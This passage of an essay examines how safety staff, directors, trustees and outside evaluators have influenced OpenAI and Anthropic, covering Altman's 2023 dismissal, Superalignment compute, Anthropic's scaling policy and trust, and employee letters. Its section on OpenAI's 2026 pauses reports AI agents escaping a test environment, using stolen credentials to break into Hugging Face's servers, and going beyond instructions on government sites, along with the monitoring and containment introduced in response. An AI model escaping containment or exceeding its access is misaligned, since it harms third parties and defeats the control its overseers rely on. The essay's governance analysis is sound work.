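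A threat to quit works best when many employees make it together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that he returned and most of the board left. This is the clearest case of staff at a frontier developer overruling those formally in charge, and they used that power to reinstate a chief executive whom safety-minded board members had tried to remove. Safety staff have never had comparable numbers. They have mostly left one at a time, some after signing non-disparagement agreements that discouraged them from explaining why.

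### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagined an AI developer in a great hurry, whose leaders say they care about AI risk but don't take seriously the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Ten employees do take it seriously. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have the wrong goals, claimed that these ten could substantially reduce the risk the company posed if they were really thoughtful.

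His claim assumes that the company is a "do-ocracy", where people who want to do something can mostly go ahead and do it. The ten have little political capital, so their work must use so few resources that letting them continue is easier than firing them. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. They also can't make anyone else's work harder, or their colleagues will undo what they set up. Within those limits, they would collect evidence of danger, set up safeguards and do research. People outside the company, who would far outnumber them, could prepare work for them to use.

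Two people who work on safety at large developers thought Shlegeris was too hopeful about what ten people could do inside a company. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic wrote that Shlegeris far overestimated both the influence and the resources of such a group. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected most to the idea of safeguards that cause colleagues no trouble. He argued that almost everything useful causes some, because large companies run on complicated systems and even asking another team for information takes up its time. He later allowed that some monitoring might cause little enough trouble to be possible. He also doubted that the ten would be well chosen, and thought ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much.

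They also disagreed about chips. Ryan Greenblatt, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure, reasoned that ten people among 1,000 researchers would be entitled to about 1% of the chips, and could get more because some of their requests would be obviously sensible. Shah started from the same 1% but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%, because other teams need more chips and do work the company values more. He didn't think the lower figure mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

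Other readers worried that the company might react by keeping teams from learning about each other's work, or by no longer hiring people who fear AI, on the grounds that they cause trouble. They also worried that once AI could do most of the work, a small trusted circle might run the important project without telling the rest of the company.

The premise of a do-ocracy has some support. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's account, describes a company where research ideas came from the bottom up and where there was no plan for the next quarter when the writer arrived. But that is one person's experience, and a company may let people start projects without letting them slow down someone else's. I think Shah's objection is the right one to raise against the strong form of Shlegeris's claim, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form.

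Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten employees remove a twentieth of that risk. They have lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, which is a lot for ten careers, provided they didn't add as much risk by speeding the company up.

Shlegeris also advised many people not to leave companies that have very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic, because so many employees there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place that one more adds less. Most of the people he had spoken to who had left did so because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. Another participant counted about six people who had used their departure from OpenAI to criticise its attitude to risk.

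### Partial insiders

Partial insiders have some of an employee's access without the job. They include outside evaluators, who may see unreleased models or talk to staff but draw no salary from the company and can criticise it more freely than employees can.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for such work, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, both of which a company can withdraw.

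In November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced on-site assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. A month earlier, the fired researchers had urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. On-site assessors still need employees to talk to them frankly, so Korbak's dismissal matters to their work even if OpenAI had good grounds for it.

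### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

OpenAI promised its flagship safety team a fifth of the computing power it had "to date", which was less than it sounded. If a developer's computing power quadruples every year, a fifth of what it has now is about 0.3% of what it will have in three years. Hatfield-Dodds used the promise to show how generous Shlegeris's 3% was, since 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had offered.

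Lazzaro notes that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources, citing an investigation by her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn. Kahn's sources said that the leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI has not published the actual figure. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company dissolved the team, less than a year after founding it. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes Leike's statement that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

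Others left too. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, William Saunders, a former member of the team, said he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told the magazine that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had gone.

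Safety staff deserve credit for the promise, since it is hard to imagine the company setting up such a team without Sutskever and Leike, but they couldn't make the company keep it. Competition for chips is the obvious explanation, but politics may have contributed. Sutskever, the team's most senior protector, had backed Altman's dismissal in November 2023 and had just lost that fight with the chief executive. The research partly survived, because Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead a team on much the same subjects. His move helped Anthropic's culture at OpenAI's expense.

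### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic had more safety-minded people at the top than any rival, and its Responsible Scaling Policy began with a stronger promise than OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to superalignment research. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause training if its models become dangerous faster than it can protect against them |
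| October 2024 | It allows itself more flexibility in testing and lengthens the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six |
| May 2025 | It narrows its stricter security standard, which no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 2026 | It drops the promise to pause on its own whatever its rivals do, and adds regular risk reports and published safety goals |

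Under the 2026 version, Anthropic would consider delaying development mainly if it were leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its stated reasons were that the tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had not acted, and that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace.

Safety-minded people argued for giving way to competitive pressure, so this was not simply a case of safety staff losing to the sales department. Holden Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy leader, was working at Anthropic by then and publicly defended the new version. He and others who fear AI had concluded that the old promise was a mistake. A critic can answer that promises to stop are meant for the moment when stopping would hurt the company, and that a company that rewrites them at that moment never really made them. Both views may be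 right. The influence of safety-minded people is easier to see in the risk reports, which give outsiders something to check, than in any decision to stop.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI was the company that paused some of its research, even though it had disappointed many of its safety staff. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research projects where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the projects resume one by one.

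On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two triggers: the break-in, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's rules. Those rules require safeguards against a Critical model even while it is in development.

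The company began monitoring every training run in which its stronger models used tools, which it had not done before. The monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the activity being monitored, not 20% of the company's total. That is still a lot, and it would have made many colleagues' work harder. Staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the scheme relies partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reveal what a model is trying to do.

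The second pause came in September. OpenAI's incident report tied it to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The first reports had linked it to agents that went beyond their instructions on government websites, because OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing those cases, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described. Training and evaluation of the most capable models resumed on 1 October. Under the safeguards set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

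During that pause OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

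Neither of the two training pauses would have happened when it did without an incident. But safety staff had helped to write the rule that made the evidence about Astra a reason to act, and someone had to run the tests. The delayed release is better evidence of the influence of safety staff, because researchers raised the objection and the company gave up a launch.

Even in that case, OpenAI was under other pressures to delay. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, the company had faced resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the break-in by 11 September, when Altman raised the idea at a staff meeting of a joint pause with rivals. It was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so postponing a training run may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.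 Lawmakers were demanding a slowdown, AI executives were due at the White House the day after the company announced the delay, and another rogue agent that week would have badly hurt its business.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a person or action. It is unusually hard to estimate for safety staff. When no accident happens, they may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. If they hadn't taken their jobs, somebody else would have, perhaps somebody nearly as careful. They may also have helped the company grow faster, which is part of their influence too.

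Comparing companies doesn't help much because there are only a few frontier developers, they copy each other's policies, and researchers move between them. Incidents and staff can also act together, with an incident determining when a company responds and its staff influencing how much it does. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, might have led to a quick repair at a company where nobody had thought about containment, but to a two-week pause at one where people had been asking for better monitoring for a year.

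The people who describe a company's safety culture are not neutral either. Companies like to credit their researchers' vigilance, employees want to believe that their work matters, and people who resigned have a reason to think that staying was useless. Dated records would be more reliable than any of these accounts. If OpenAI published when its staff first asked for the monitoring it introduced in August 2026, and how managers replied, readers could see whether the company took its staff seriously before its agents broke into someone else's servers.

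## Board seats, grants and private agreements

A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch has to persuade someone, but a director can vote on who runs the company, and a signed agreement can bind managers who still disagree. People who fear advanced AI have therefore sought formal rights as well as jobs, and some companies have created such rights themselves. The value of these arrangements has depended on what each side gave, who knew the terms, and who could undo them.

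### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and the foundation received no shares. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) set out the terms and reasons the same month. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed the wider partnership in reply.

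The foundation expected far more benefit from the partnership than from what the money bought. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that employed leading researchers and were openly trying to build world-changing AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It hoped this closeness would help it make safety research more respectable and shape policy discussions if such AI came soon. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, study of future policy problems and good basic research.

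The page ends by disclosing personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Readers who got that far could discount the foundation's judgement, but the disclosure didn't remove the conflict of interest. The foundation wrote that its high opinion of OpenAI and DeepMind rested largely on its technical advisers' views, and it didn't record whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves.

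Some people thought $30 million was a bargain, since OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged about $1 billion. The writer Benjamin Ross Hoffman disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the visible support of a major funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He worried most that a donor arriving a year later would see OpenAI on the foundation's list and take that as an endorsement. If the other groups on the list had also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, the donor would think everyone agreed.

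One commenter, who disclosed a friendship with a person linking the two organisations, saw no sign that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, because it already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that pledges aren't cash, so $30 million might have been a large share of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman answered that this would be no better, because the foundation would then have substantially enlarged an organisation that he thought was increasing the risk. Both of his possibilities could be partly true, and a seat might still have been worthwhile, but he was right that the dollar figure left out much of the downside.

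Defenders of the grant say Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and got other leaders to spend time on them. They admit it is very hard to show what one director changed. They are confident that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but they think it would probably have run short of money earlier and set up its for-profit arm before 2019.

A critic of this defence compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. On those invented numbers, 30 extra draws would raise the chance of success by nearly ten percentage points for a lab that could already afford 100, but by almost nothing for one that could afford 1,000. The grant's harm therefore depends heavily on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could have had access to.

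Karnofsky kept his seat only slightly longer than the payments lasted. In 2021 Daniela Amodei, by then married to him, helped to found Anthropic, and he left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. The published terms set no length for his seat and gave Open Philanthropy no right to name a successor, so the seat it had paid for lasted only as long as he could keep it. Some people in AI safety later thought that giving up the seat so easily was a worse mistake than paying for it.

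### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had shrunk to six people. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora did not work for the company. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

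The board was small partly because its members had been quarrelling. Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, pointed to a New York Times report that they had been fighting for more than a year, including over who should replace departed directors. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

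Sutskever began by talking to the three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo in an email that disappears after it is read. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

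The directors did little to check the accusations. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo, because it hadn't occurred to him. One accusation was that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had only thought he knew the facts, and that the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. Toner testified that the board also hadn't heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) live blog of the trial.

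The directors still had serious complaints. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and by then she was used to the board not being told much (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley testified that other people at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

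An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Trust and safety are hard to separate completely, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it can't oversee safety either. But nobody has shown that concern about a particular model prompted the vote.

According to Lopatto (2026), Altman warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they told him it was too late to stop. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Dastin and Dugar (2023) reported in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* that by Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more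 than 700 employees were threatening to leave.

Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting for the dismissal. He later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company, but it was an alarming thing to tell people who worked there.

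Murati's testimony is especially damaging to the directors, because she had supplied most of their evidence. She too wanted Altman back, and said the board had not been open about the dismissal or followed a process that people could trust. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later complained that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

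Altman returned four days after his dismissal. In court, Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman that his conditions for returning had included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Of the four who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft could reverse their choice without disputing that authority. OpenAI needed its researchers, who could leave, and computing power, much of which Microsoft supplied. Nadella said publicly at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that she found this terrifying because it amounted to complete control. Nadella testified that he had been trying to reassure people who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

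The board could have prepared better by checking Sutskever's evidence, writing an explanation that would convince employees, and sounding out Microsoft. But every extra person who knew made it more likely that Altman would hear of the plan and stop it. The secrecy made the vote possible but left the directors with hardly any allies afterward.

Boards normally don't tell chief executives about plans to dismiss them until the vote. The case for secrecy was weaker after this vote, when hundreds of people had to decide whether to accept the result. Much of the evidence came out only because Musk sued. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The trial therefore left the rival accounts of the dismissal unresolved.

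### The talk of a merger with Anthropic

OpenAI's directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend. Dastin and Dugar reported at the time, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and had raised the idea of merging the companies, and that Amodei had declined both.

Sutskever later gave a different account under oath. He remembered Toner telling the directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had made the first contact. Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call. They were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the plan, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive.

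When the deposition became public, Toner wrote in a post reprinted by Marketing AI Institute that she hadn't made the call happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's memory of the other directors supporting a merger. In her own testimony, she said the board had discussed both a merger and Amodei as chief executive, and that she had thought it "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones.

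Everyone agrees that the talks happened and quickly failed, but people still dispute who began them and how much the directors liked the idea. Toner's statements are consistent with each other, since she could have considered the option without supporting it. Sutskever may have mistaken her willingness to listen for enthusiasm. Both had reasons to prefer their own version. Toner was defending her reputation, and Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

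In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked questions that connected Toner to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky, through his marriage, to Anthropic. The lawyer also asked about an article Toner had published in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He had thought it was close to inappropriate for an OpenAI director, and at one point he had supported asking Toner to leave.

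These connections don't show that anybody dismissed Altman in order to hand the company to Anthropic. The board suddenly needed someone to run a frontier AI developer and had few candidates, and Amodei had been a senior researcher at OpenAI. But the directors discussed giving control to a direct competitor while their own employees were still waiting to hear why Altman had gone. The public first learned of the talks from anonymous sources, which made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

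### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A few months before OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic set up its own check on commercial pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security and who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually a majority of three.

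Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That status gives directors some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit, but it can't make them want to, so the trust exists to choose directors who might want to.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the board had seven seats and the trust had the right to fill four. The seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They hold these votes through a single share owned by Founder LLC, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy.

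| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | A board committee can send decisions about one of the four to a staff vote |
| The seven founders | Cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes and elect three directors | They must reach a majority among themselves |
| Public shareholders | Cast one vote per share | The founders can outvote them all |
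| Employees | Decide a dispute over one of the trust's directors | The board committee must first refer it to them |

On paper, the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three and could presumably dismiss the chief executive. However, *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes a TechCrunch report of a special rule for one of the four seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the employees decide.

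Without that seat, the trust would have only three of the seven directors, so employees could decide who controls the board in a serious conflict, much as OpenAI's staff did informally in 2023. Many of Anthropic's employees take AI risk seriously, and they know the company far better than five trustees could. But employees often own shares in their company, whereas Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial stake.

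Vacancies can weaken the trust too. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's charter in early October, before the listing. The trust had chosen three directors: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty. Shareholders had chosen the other three, Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided the matter if the two groups had voted against each other.

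The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders may be able to amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's founding agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly how this works. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, they could block amendments sought by investors who lose patience, but the trust would also depend on the founders' continued support. They may need to protect it soon, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market.

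Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders had helped to select the first trustees, which could either protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also hadn't seen any explicit rule that a decision to release a powerful but dangerous model must go to the board. If managers can release such a model without the board's approval, the trust's main remedy is to replace directors afterwards, when it may be too late.

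### Paul Christiano and OpenAI's safety committee

Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. The foundation owned 26% of the company after the restructuring and can appoint or remove every one of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

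Altman or someone he designates normally makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from an internal group, so the committee matters most when it disagrees with him.

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its board and this committee in September 2026 and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He put the risk of losing control of AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

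Christiano got a vote on a small and potentially powerful committee, and OpenAI got an expert who had led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. OpenAI could also use his good reputation, so Hoffman's objection to the 2017 grant applies here too. Christiano declined to endorse the company's safety practices and asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The foundation praised him as an independent voice and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthened its governance.

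Christiano had another conflict of interest as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The foundation disclosed this in its announcement and said he would stay out of all the center's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. That protects the government's impartiality, but the center loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which he had worked on there.

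The foundation's independence from the company is much less clear. In June 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Two other committee members, D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone, had votes on both boards. Altman, whom the company's board can dismiss, also sat on the foundation's board.

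OpenAI had already said that a second director would join Kolter as a non-voting observer within a year, so the position would have existed even if Christiano had refused it. His counterfactual influence depends on how differently he votes and argues from whoever would have taken it instead. The difference could still be large, since few candidates know as much as he does about how training can go wrong.

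The foundation has a financial reason to hesitate before stopping a launch. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and by May 2026 OpenAI's lawyer cited an estimate of $200 billion. The foundation plans to use this wealth to fund medical research and other good causes, so halting a release could reduce what it has to give away. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thought the arrangement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that because so many directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

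The committee has an advantage over the board that dismissed Altman, because employees would probably accept a delayed model more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive. The agreement with California also gives a public official a reason to object if the company ignores the committee. But the committee can only stop a model it knows enough about, and it depends on the company for most of its information. OpenAI paused its most advanced training 11 days after announcing Christiano's appointment, but the timing alone is no evidence that he or the committee had a part in it.

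### Anthropic's confidential bill

Companies can also use private documents to influence the rules they will have to follow. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, people who evaluate AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

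Requiring a court's approval is defensible, because officials can abuse the power to ban a product, and a judge would make them produce evidence. But the draft put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to stop, as NASA's managers did with the engineers who worried about *Columbia*. The word "imminent" makes the proof harder, because researchers may have good evidence that a model is dangerous without knowing when it will do harm.

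Anthropic responded to the complaint about state laws by saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The public evidence doesn't show whether the drafting was careless or Anthropic wanted the broad version. Publication led the company to correct a mistake if the drafting was careless, and made the broad version harder to get if it was deliberate.

The members of Congress who received the draft presumably knew who was asking and what for, so this was ordinary lobbying, in which companies often offer legislators a text. The draft was private only from everyone else, including the safety advocates who objected once they could read it. It was also much easier to undo than a transfer of voting rights, because Congress could ignore it and would have to debate any bill in public before passing it. Still, the first draft of a law often determines what people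 argue about later, and critics had no chance to object to this one until Politico published it. Anthropic could have heard their criticism sooner by publishing the draft itself.

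## Employees who press their companies in public

Employees who sign an open letter publish their demand, so managers, rival companies and the public learn of it at the same time. By contrast, critics of Anthropic's draft bill could object only after someone leaked it. A researcher who slowly changes her team's habits may never state a demand, and a director can vote without persuading the staff. People who sign a letter usually have no such vote, so their influence depends on how much the company would lose if they left and how bad it would look to ignore them.

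Frontier AI developers can lose a lot when employees quit, because experienced researchers are scarce and a rival will often hire them within weeks. The threat to quit that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 worked because nearly everyone joined it. Public pressure has usually come from far fewer people. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a 2024 letter from one such group of current and former staff. In 2026 employees publicly pressed their companies over military contracts, a company president's political donations and the speed of AI research.

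### The February letter on military AI

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees there feared that each company would give in because it expected the other to.

Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They demanded that both companies keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They also argued that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military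 AI limits*. Publishing the signatures was therefore one way to counter that strategy. If OpenAI's managers could see that hundreds of Google employees also wanted to refuse, they had less reason to assume that Google would take the work.

The open letter gained signatures quickly. Axios counted just over 200 at 5:30 one Thursday afternoon, about four-fifths of them from Google, and Engadget soon counted more than 450. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand. The organisers verified signatures, let people stay anonymous, and said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already supported Anthropic's position.

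Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so its staff were asking it to reverse a decision. The staff making the request were a tiny part of a parent company with nearly 200,000 employees, though most of those employees don't work on AI. The letter expressed a "hope" that leaders would stand together, and it made no threats.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Amodei called its approach "safety theater", meaning that the protections were for show. Altman replied, apparently with Anthropic in mind, that it was "bad for society" for companies to set democratic norms aside because they don't like the government in power.

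Altman had a point, since nobody elected the engineers who signed, and voters might reasonably want elected officials to decide how their country defends itself. But the signers were only asking their own employers not to supply such systems, which leaves the government free to develop them with other suppliers or change the law.

The letter didn't keep the companies united, but some employees went further. When Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, staff of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it. Fortune called this an unusual show of solidarity.

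### OpenAI's president and Leading the Future

A super PAC is an American political fund that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of such funds and an affiliated nonprofit, announced more than $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. It supports federal rules for AI but spent $10 million on a campaign to stop states from making their own. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million, half of what they had pledged, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

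At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the network. An employee described the meeting to the news site Transformer. Some staff were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

OpenAI replied on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It also condemned astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

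Many employees were pleased with the statement. The alignment researcher Jason Wolfe said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

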